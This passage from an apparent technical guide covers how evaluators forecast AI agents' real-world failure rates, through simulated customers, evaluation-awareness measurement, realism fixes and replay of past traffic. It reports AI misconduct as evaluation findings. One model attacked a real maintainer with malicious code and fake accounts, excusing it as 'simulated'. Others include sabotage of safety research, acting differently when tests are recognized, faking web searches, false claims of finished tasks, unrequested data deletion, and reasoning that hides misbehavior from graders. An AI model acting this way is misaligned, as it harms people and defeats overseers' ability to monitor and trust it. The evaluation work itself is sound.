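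The decision may not require a precise frequency. Suppose the refund agent saves the shop $1 per conversation compared with human staff, and a known attack works 20% of the time. The agent stops being worthwhile when the share of conversations that use the attack exceeds 1/(0.20 × loss per success):

| Loss per successful attack | Break-even share of conversations |
|---|---|
| $100 | 5% |
| $10,000 | 0.05% |
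| $1 million | 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000 |

If the payment tool limits the loss to $100, the shop can release the agent without knowing exactly what share of conversations will be attacks, as long as it is confident the share will be below 5%. If the same attack could expose the customer database at a cost of $1 million, even one attempt every three months would be too many. Records of past traffic can't rule out that rate for a new product, so the shop should plan for the worst case and remove the agent's access to the database before release.

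## Checking the simulation against real users, tools and settings

Most of the tests described so far use simulated customers, tools or settings. To find out how much the simulation distorts the results, an evaluator can run the same agent on the same tasks, once with the simulated part and once with the real one, and compare the outcomes in each stratum.

### One part at a time

The shop can check its simulated customers by recruiting people, giving them the same instructions, and letting them chat with the refund agent. It can check the test tools by sending 1,000 logged order lookups to both the live database and its test copy, then comparing the replies, including errors and delays. It shouldn't experiment with real customers' refunds, but employees can place real orders and ask for their money back. To check the setting, testers can repeat some tasks in the website's own chat window,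 where a long message or an attachment may not get through.

Replacing all the simulated parts with real ones at once can hide errors that cancel. If easygoing simulated customers lower the failure rate by 3 points and an unreliable test copy of the refund tool raises it by 3, the simulated failure rate will match the real one until somebody repairs the copy. It is safer to replace one part at a time and then all of them together.

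Testing with real users is expensive, which limits how small a difference this check can detect. If the agent succeeds about half the time, comparing 200 simulated conversations with 200 real ones gives the difference in success rates a standard error of 5 percentage points, so only a gap of about 10 points or more can be distinguished from chance. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 1,200 conversations of each kind. For rare failures, the evaluator may have to compare how often the steps that lead to them occur, such as customers giving the wrong order number.

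### Why a matching average is not enough

Suppose the shop measures how often the agent resolves a request without help from staff, in a test with equal numbers of one-item and several-item requests (the numbers are invented):

| Requests | Success with simulated customers | Success with real customers |
|---|---|---|
| One item | 98% | 88% |
| Several items | 62% | 72% |
| Average in the test, half of each | 80% | 80% |
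| Average in the shop, 90% one item | 94.4% | 86.4% |

Simulated customers make easy requests easier for the agent than real customers do, perhaps because they supply every detail at once, and they make hard requests harder, perhaps because they never simplify a request that the agent has misunderstood. These errors cancel out when results are averaged over the test's requests, but not when they are averaged over the shop's, because most of the shop's requests are easy.

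The calibration error measures these gaps without letting them cancel. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, define it as

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|, summed over the difficulty levels i

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the shop's test, the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points, even though the average success rates are equal.

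### Real customers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues applied this measure to the retail tasks of *τ-bench*. To sort the 115 tasks by difficulty, they ran each one five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three at each success rate from zero out of five to five out of five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these tasks, two harder and two easier, with the same agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

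The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. The simulated average was 50%, but only because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The calibration error was 15.1 points, about three times the gap between the averages:

| Difficulty level | Success with simulated customers | Success with US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
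| Fourth hardest | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of the other four | 60% | About 50% |

The last row is calculated from the overall averages. With equal weights, the error is (30.8 + 21.0 + 4 × 9.7)/6 = 15.1 points. Simulated customers therefore made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and the rest look easier.

Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing five times in a row and being put in the 0% group. The agent would then do better on that group in a second round, even if the simulated customers stayed the same. Each level's simulated rate also comes from only 15 episodes. At the 60% level, that gives a standard error of about 13 points, so the 21-point gap there is less than two standard errors. Running the simulation again on the 18 chosen tasks and using only the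 new scores would remove the sorting effect.

The differences between groups of participants are more solid, because they compare people with people:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
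| US, African American Vernacular English, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The gap between the two US dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Every Standard American English speaker in the study was White and every African American Vernacular English speaker was Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not significant. A shop with customers from several such groups should treat each group as a stratum, since one simulated customer can't match both 50.6%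 and 39.4%.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The difference of almost 9 points is about three standard errors, though it comes from only three runs with each simulator. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

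Testing with simulated customers can also lead engineers to focus on the wrong problem. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but for 24% of those with people. People caused the failure themselves more often than simulated customers did, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. An engineer who read only simulated failures would spend too little time helping the agent deal with confused customers.

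### A larger comparison

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 451 US participants with 31 user simulators on all 165 retail and airline tasks, using an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The researchers also had three separate groups of people do the tasks, and the calibration error between groups was 8.1 points. This baseline is important because random variation always adds to a sum of absolute gaps, so even a perfect simulator would not score zero. GPT-4o had an error of 9.6 points, hardly more than another group of people would have. GPT-5.1 had an error of 17.2 points, and one model fine-tuned to seem human had an error of 22.0. The sorting problem is smaller in this study because the researchers based each task's difficulty on the average over all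 the simulators.

GPT-4o's low error is surprising because its messages were unlike people's. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's. An evaluator who wants to forecast a failure rate should therefore check outcomes directly rather than judge a simulator by how natural it sounds.

Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and that, on average, agents tend to do better with them than with people. Both also found that better prompts are not a reliable fix. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to limit its politeness, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. In the larger study, a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually,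 push back and show frustration made it less polite but raised the calibration error from 18 to 29 points on the 50 tasks tested.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that 11 of their 18 tasks changed difficulty level under the politeness instruction, and they conclude that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. This is weak evidence for that conclusion because, with five runs per task, chance alone would move about seven tasks on average, even if every original success rate were exactly right.

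The human data in these comparisons is also limited, because participants in both studies played a role and had no money of their own at stake. The larger study also used a language model to remove conversations in which people played the role badly. In a check, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that one researcher had labeled acceptable. It may have removed some careless or confused people, whom a real shop would still have to serve.

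Real users can also reveal faults in the scoring. In the larger study, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those marked as successes. If the shop's scores differ from its customers' judgments this often, a more realistic simulated customer won't fix the result.

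The researchers recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. The evaluator can then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

An agent may also recognize that it is in a test, even if the customers are people and the tools work. The easiest way to measure this is to search the agent's messages and written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". An evaluator can also ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the first unprompted awareness and the second prompted awareness. A model may recognize a test when asked, yet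 never consider the possibility while it works.

With access to a model's internals, researchers can also look for activations associated with recognizing a test. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, and hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarizes the results. About 29% of the transcripts in the main set of behavioral tests showed internal signs of awareness. The breakdown by turn was:

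| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Both internal and stated | 0.3% |

The model said outright that it might be in a test in only 1.1% of turns. A search of its text would have missed about 96% of the turns with clear internal signs of awareness, so a low rate of stated awareness doesn't show that a model is unaware. The internal method also gave no clear sign in nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the model stated its awareness, so neither method's rate is an upper limit on awareness.

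In one set of its own audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being evaluated, but said this precaution was far from enough.

### Whether awareness changes behavior

An agent's awareness that it is being tested biases the measured failure rate only if the agent acts differently because of it. If the refund agent recognizes every test but follows the policy exactly as it would in the shop, the measured rate is still right.

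Evaluators can check whether recognizing a test changes the agent's behavior by changing one cue and keeping everything else the same. Comparing episodes in which the agent mentions a test with the other episodes is less reliable, because the clumsiest forgeries may be both the easiest to recognize as part of a test and the easiest to refuse. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of 1,000 manipulative conversations when the customers have realistic names, and in 6% of the same 1,000 when every customer is called "Test User" (these numbers are also invented). The difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the name probably makes the agent more careful. Equal rates would show only that the name makes no difference, since the agent might recognize both versions as tests.

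How closely tests match real use matters most when a company uses test behavior to argue that a model is safe. The sabotage argument in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* relies partly on alignment tests run before release. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 also claims that the model could not undermine such tests, and discusses evaluation awareness and realism under that claim. The argument needs this claim because a model could pass the tests by behaving well only when it recognized them.

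### When a model says that nothing is real

Awareness can also make a model behave worse, but this is hard to interpret, as an incident in July 2026 shows. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person, but the attack caused no real-world harm.

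*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test in simulation. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall.

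These replays indicate that the model's remarks about a simulation may have been an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. Developers therefore have less reason to dismiss bad behavior in a test on the grounds that the model knew the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies.

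A September 2026 review by Anthropic gives the model's belief a larger role. In four other incidents, an evaluation partner's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. When Anthropic re-created these incidents, its models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated. The belief may have caused the harm, or the models may have stated it to justify what they were about to do. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to change the belief and see whether the behavior changes. AISI's edited summaries attempt this, though a model can read that its target is real and not believe it.

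### What realism can fix

Evaluators can make a test harder to recognize by starting from real transcripts, by giving the agent working infrastructure, or by removing telltale cues.

A recorded opening gives the agent a history that nobody wrote for the test. Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in its transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Every run started at that point, so the 83% doesn't show how often an agent gets there. The other models also started from an opening that another model had produced, and they might never have produced it themselves. After the opening, the evaluator still has to supply the replies of people and tools, which can reveal that it is a test.

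Tests that start from a constructed transcript have the same limits. In April 2026, AISI had models continue partly completed transcripts in which sabotage of safety research was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advises caution about the results because models are increasingly aware of evaluations and because the tests cover only some kinds of misbehavior. Opus 4.7 could have scored zero because it behaved better or because it was better at recognizing the test.

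Working infrastructure helps after the opening because an agent that can open files, run programs and get consistent answers meets fewer contradictions than one given improvised tool replies. Souly and colleagues built a realistic setting for a coding assistant inside an AI company, and the models they tested could not reliably tell its transcripts from real deployment data. That is good evidence for those models in that setting, but a newer model may detect differences they missed. Realistic tools can also do real damage, as the July incident showed, so the evaluator has to block dangerous actions. But a blocked connection may reveal the test.

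Removing cues takes less work. The shop can replace "Test User" with ordinary names, vary the order numbers and add the spelling mistakes that customers make. Anthropic has added similar measures to make tests more realistic in Petri, its tool for automated behavioral audits. But evaluators can remove only the cues they know about. AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and took steps to hide the location from the agent. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

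Sometimes the scenario itself is the cue. A refund agent that keeps notes between conversations could notice that half its customers have forged documents, even if each forgery is convincing. Mixing manipulative requests into ordinary traffic at their real rate of 1% removes this cue, but the shop then needs about 100 conversations for each manipulative request it tests.

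## Forecasting failure rates by replaying past traffic

An evaluator who has records of real conversations can replay them instead of inventing customers and guessing how often each kind of request comes up. Forged documents, for example, then appear as often as they did in real traffic. Williams and colleagues used this idea to build a forecasting method called Deployment Simulation, and compared its forecasts with the failure rates OpenAI measured after release.

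### From recorded messages to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from the previous model's recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
2. Let the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in a set-up as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
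4. Write a grader for each kind of failure, which here means a prompt that tells another language model what to flag. Freeze the graders and run them on the new replies. The share they flag is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Suppose the shop wants to replace its refund agent with a new version (the numbers are still invented). It replays 100,000 of the past month's roughly 480,000 customer messages through the new version. If the new version fails as often as the old one, in 0.035% of replies, the replay will contain about 35 failures, and sampling alone will give the forecast a relative error of about 17%. The shop doesn't have to write test cases, but it does have to make sure that a replayed refund doesn't pay out real money.

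The last step works only if the measurements stay comparable. OpenAI published replay estimates for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and then changed its pipeline substantially. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the rates it later measured for GPT-5.5 were no longer comparable with those estimates, so OpenAI could not check the estimates fairly. An evaluator who plans to change the pipeline should keep the old version until they have used it to score the old forecasts.

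### The study of four GPT-5 releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. The conversations came from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories, 11 of which concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern misbehavior, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the final reply in each conversation.

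The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, before the release, then improved the pipeline after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The team made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but too late for a company to use them in deciding whether to release the model.

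The researchers compared replay with two simpler forecasts. The first assumes that each failure rate will be the same as the previous model's. The second uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. It covers only nine of the harmful-content categories. For each category, the researchers fitted a line to the results of three earlier models to convert test scores into forecast rates. Three points are few for fitting a line, so the second forecast is a fairly weak baseline.

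### Predicting the direction of change

Knowing whether a failure will become more or less common helps with a release decision. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, replay's accuracy was 84%.

These figures cover only categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows which those are until after the release. Across all 27 cases that both methods cover, replay was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the challenging prompts were correct in 9 and replay in 8.

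The challenging prompts produced six errors on the 13 large changes, three of them in the extremism category. The models passed every challenging prompt in that category, so the test showed no difference between them, and the researchers counted each tie as an error. Without extremism, replay was correct on 9 of 10 large changes and the challenging prompts on 7 of 10.

An evaluator knows before a release how large a change replay predicts. Based on the published rates, which are rounded, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. The predicted direction was right in 10 of those 12, but the real change was that large in only 7. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, though the real change may be smaller.

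### Predicting the rate itself

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to a forecast of 15 or 6.7 failures when 10 occur.

A correlation this high is easy to get, because some failures are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that puts the categories in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with them. The correlation calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the forecast of no change, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

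The registered comparison used a stricter score, the average log loss. If a grader flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate is p, the loss is

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The loss is lower when the forecast made the observed count more probable. The researchers averaged the difference in loss over the categories and calculated how often chance alone would favor replay at least as much:

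| Forecasts | Probability, against no change | Probability, against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Replay never did significantly better than assuming no change. Its advantage over forecasts from the challenging prompts shrank when the researchers fixed a mistake that had made those forecasts worse. They made that correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

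A few common failures largely determine this score. Replay predicted 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, but 322 occurred. This 2.5-fold error worsened its score more than a 21-fold error in a rarer category. If fabricated facts had been excluded, replay would have had the better average. The study couldn't show that replay is better than assuming no change, but with so few influential categories, it doesn't rule out an advantage.

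Replay had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Selecting large changes puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because by definition it is wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories. Even so, the pattern suggests that a team can start from the previous model's real failure rates and use replay to look for signs of a large change.

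### Fidelity error and prefix error

A replay forecast can be wrong because the set-up differs from the live product (fidelity error) or because the old conversations differ from the new ones (prefix error). Williams and colleagues separated the two after the release by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations:

forecast rate / live rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / live rate)

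The first ratio compares the same model in the same set-up on two sets of prefixes, so it measures prefix error. The second compares replayed and real replies to the same traffic, so it measures fidelity error. For every 100,000 replies, the shop's new agent might fail 20 times on old prefixes, 25 times on new ones, and 50 times in live use. The forecast would then be too low by a factor of 2.5, the product of a prefix error of 1.25 and a fidelity error of 2.

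The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay forecast a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been off by a factor of only about 3. Since prefix error alone never exceeded a factor of about 2.5, the fidelity error for calculator hacking must have been at least eightfold. The researchers suspect that fidelity errors arose mainly because the software they used to generate replies differed from the live product's, a problem they have since addressed.

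Replay was more useful for discovering this failure than for forecasting its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of that model's replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. But calculator hacking was relatively common, and it was the only significant new kind of misbehavior they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, so this one success is limited evidence that the search would find rarer failures.

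An evaluator can measure fidelity error before a release by replaying the old model on its own traffic and comparing the replayed failure rate with the real one. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misbehavior. The errors for harmful content were mostly consistent with chance, but several of those for misbehavior were too large to be chance. This check can't reveal fidelity errors that affect only the new model, such as those that appear when it uses a tool in a way the old model never did.

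Sometimes processing the records causes the error. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from conversations led its grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none, and that the effect might differ between the two models it was comparing.

If the replay set-up distorts both models' rates equally, comparing their replayed rates cancels the distortion. GPT-5.2 harassed people in 56.0 of 100,000 real replies but 37.6 of 100,000 replayed ones. GPT-5.4's replayed rate was 36.5, which looks like a large improvement on 56.0 but is almost no change from 37.6. Its real rate was later found to be 63.4. OpenAI now reports changes between two replays for this reason. It used this comparison to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, in 0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%.

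The same idea can correct a forecast rate by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's replayed rate to the old model's. For harassment this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast was. But across the nine harmful-content categories with published figures, the correction improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one about the same. The correction is most worth trying when the replay of the old model is clearly biased.

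### Which weeks to sample

A long sampling period provides more conversations and averages out seasonal changes, while a short, recent one better resembles the traffic the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues chose a long period, taking GPT-5.2 conversations from December 11 to January 31. They checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts on conversations from March 12 to 26, so at least 40 days separated the two samples.

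They later concluded that more recent data might have been better. For the median category, the failure rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. In the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. OpenAI also revised its models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all the variation came from users.

The shop can plot its old agent's failure rate by week before choosing which period to replay. If the rate is steady, a longer period adds data at little risk. If manipulative requests have been rising since November, the latest week is the better guide, and at 16,000 replies a day it still provides 112,000 replies.

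### Whether a model recognizes a replay

Replay should be hard to recognize as a test, because the opening really did come from a user. To check this, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2 on its own traffic and measured evaluation awareness in three ways. Besides asking the model to label each conversation, as described earlier, they searched its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it:

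| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the developer's or user's aims, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the scoring. On all three measures, replay was much closer to real use than these tests were. But the conditions favored replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. In a forecast, the new model continues another model's writing, which could be unfamiliar to it.

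Later results for coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so it isn't a clean baseline. Astra may show more evaluation awareness in every setting, or something artificial about the replay may have triggered it. Replaying Astra on its own real tasks, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.2, would help separate these explanations. The problem may also be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

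### Simulating the tools

A chatbot's next reply may need only the conversation, but a coding agent might run hundreds of commands before it replies, and the results depend on files and services that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees and gave the simulator four aids:

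- The original record of the task. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need outside services.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look things up but not change them.

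To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one, in random order, and asked which was real. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

As with simulated customers, a replay can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate. More direct evidence comes from a replay of GPT-5.4 on internal traffic, which produced rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones, roughly within the margin of error.

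The records also give the simulator the least information when the new agent does something the old one didn't, which is the behavior an evaluator most needs to see. If the shop's old agent always looked up an order before paying a refund, the records show what the lookup returns, but the simulator has to infer the result if the new agent tries to edit the order instead.

Later judges have been somewhat better at telling simulated continuations from real ones. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42% of the time in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% of the time in tests of GPT-6 Astra. Both the tools and the agent differ in these comparisons, so the judge might be detecting unrealistic tools or a difference in style between the old and new agents.

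OpenAI uses these replays mainly to compare models. The replays predicted more severe misbehavior from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model. This is encouraging evidence for the method in internal use, though OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

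The replay produced 34 flags for severe misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. That is 53% fewer, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the flags are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the grader relies partly on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' did. Some of the decrease could therefore come from misbehavior that the grader missed.

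Evaluation awareness could also have made Astra behave better. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This check covers only awareness that appears in the reasoning.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the company that runs a model has its recent traffic. Outside evaluators can instead replay WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people who wrote to the chatbot received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

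Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their failure-rate forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower failure rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is significantly better than chance, but not reliable enough to choose between models with similar failure rates.

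*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside evaluator could use such forecasts to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a new version is 30% worse.

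Replaying WildChat conversations can elicit failures that didn't exist when users wrote the messages. With GPT-5.1, it produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use. But it predicts failures in tool use poorly. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, as in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

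Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misbehavior rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. A grader generally needs to see a model's doubts to tell that the model is hiding them, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public data also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag replies it judged misaligned. For the 11 models with published scores from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising because Petri creates elaborate high-stakes scenarios, while most WildChat conversations are brief and ordinary. Replies to WildChat prompts may reflect a general tendency toward safe behavior,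 or everyday errors may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they note that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

### What a replay leaves out

Replay usually tests one reply at a time. The user's next recorded message responded to the old model, so it may make no sense after the new model's reply. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Simulating several turns may still help with failures that build up gradually. If the new refund agent gives in only after a customer has argued with it for five messages, replaying one reply shows how it behaves after the old agent's first four replies, not after four of its own.

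The study also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, use through other companies' software, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Williams and colleagues applied the same filters when they checked the forecasts, so the study's accuracy figures don't cover the excluded conversations. The shop would have the same problem if it deleted every chat that contained a photo, since forged receipts often arrive as images.

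Using the same graders before and after the release creates a similar blind spot. If a grader misses half of all violations both times, the forecast can match the later measurement exactly even though both are half the true rate. Someone still has to check a sample of the grader's labels by hand, including labels on replies it didn't flag.

Old conversations also reflect what people expected from the old model. If the shop's new agent can change delivery addresses, customers will start to ask for that, and some will try to redirect other people's parcels. Last month's refund requests won't include these attempts, so the shop needs to write new test cases for the address tool before anyone uses it. The study covered four successive releases of one chatbot, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model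 can do.

Finally, a replay can miss failures that are too rare to appear in its sample. OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at about 1 failure in 200,000 messages. A new kind of failure has to be more common than that to be discovered. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of about 700,000, a failure that occurs in 2.9 of 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search could miss failures that are much rarer.

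Evaluators can extend this range by using importance sampling to replay risky conversations more often. OpenAI is developing ways to find these conversations. Its *Research and Releases* describes one called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models. The shop may need a similar method because, even if its 100,000 replayed replies contain no leaked addresses, the actual rate could still be as high as one leak every two days under the rule of three.

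## Carrying test results over to deployment

### Reweighting to a new mix

Reweighting means applying new shares to the failure rates that the evaluator has already measured in each stratum, without running another episode. If manipulative requests to the refund agent rise from 1% to 5% and routine ones fall to 86%, the forecast is

0.86 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0068, or 0.68%

(The shop's numbers in this section are invented.) The shop needs only the new share of each kind of conversation, so it can sort recent conversations without checking what the agent did in them. A keyword filter can sort them if the shop knows the filter's error rates. Suppose the filter flags 80% of manipulative requests and 2% of all others. If it flags 5.9% of this week's conversations, the share of manipulative requests is (5.9 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 5%.

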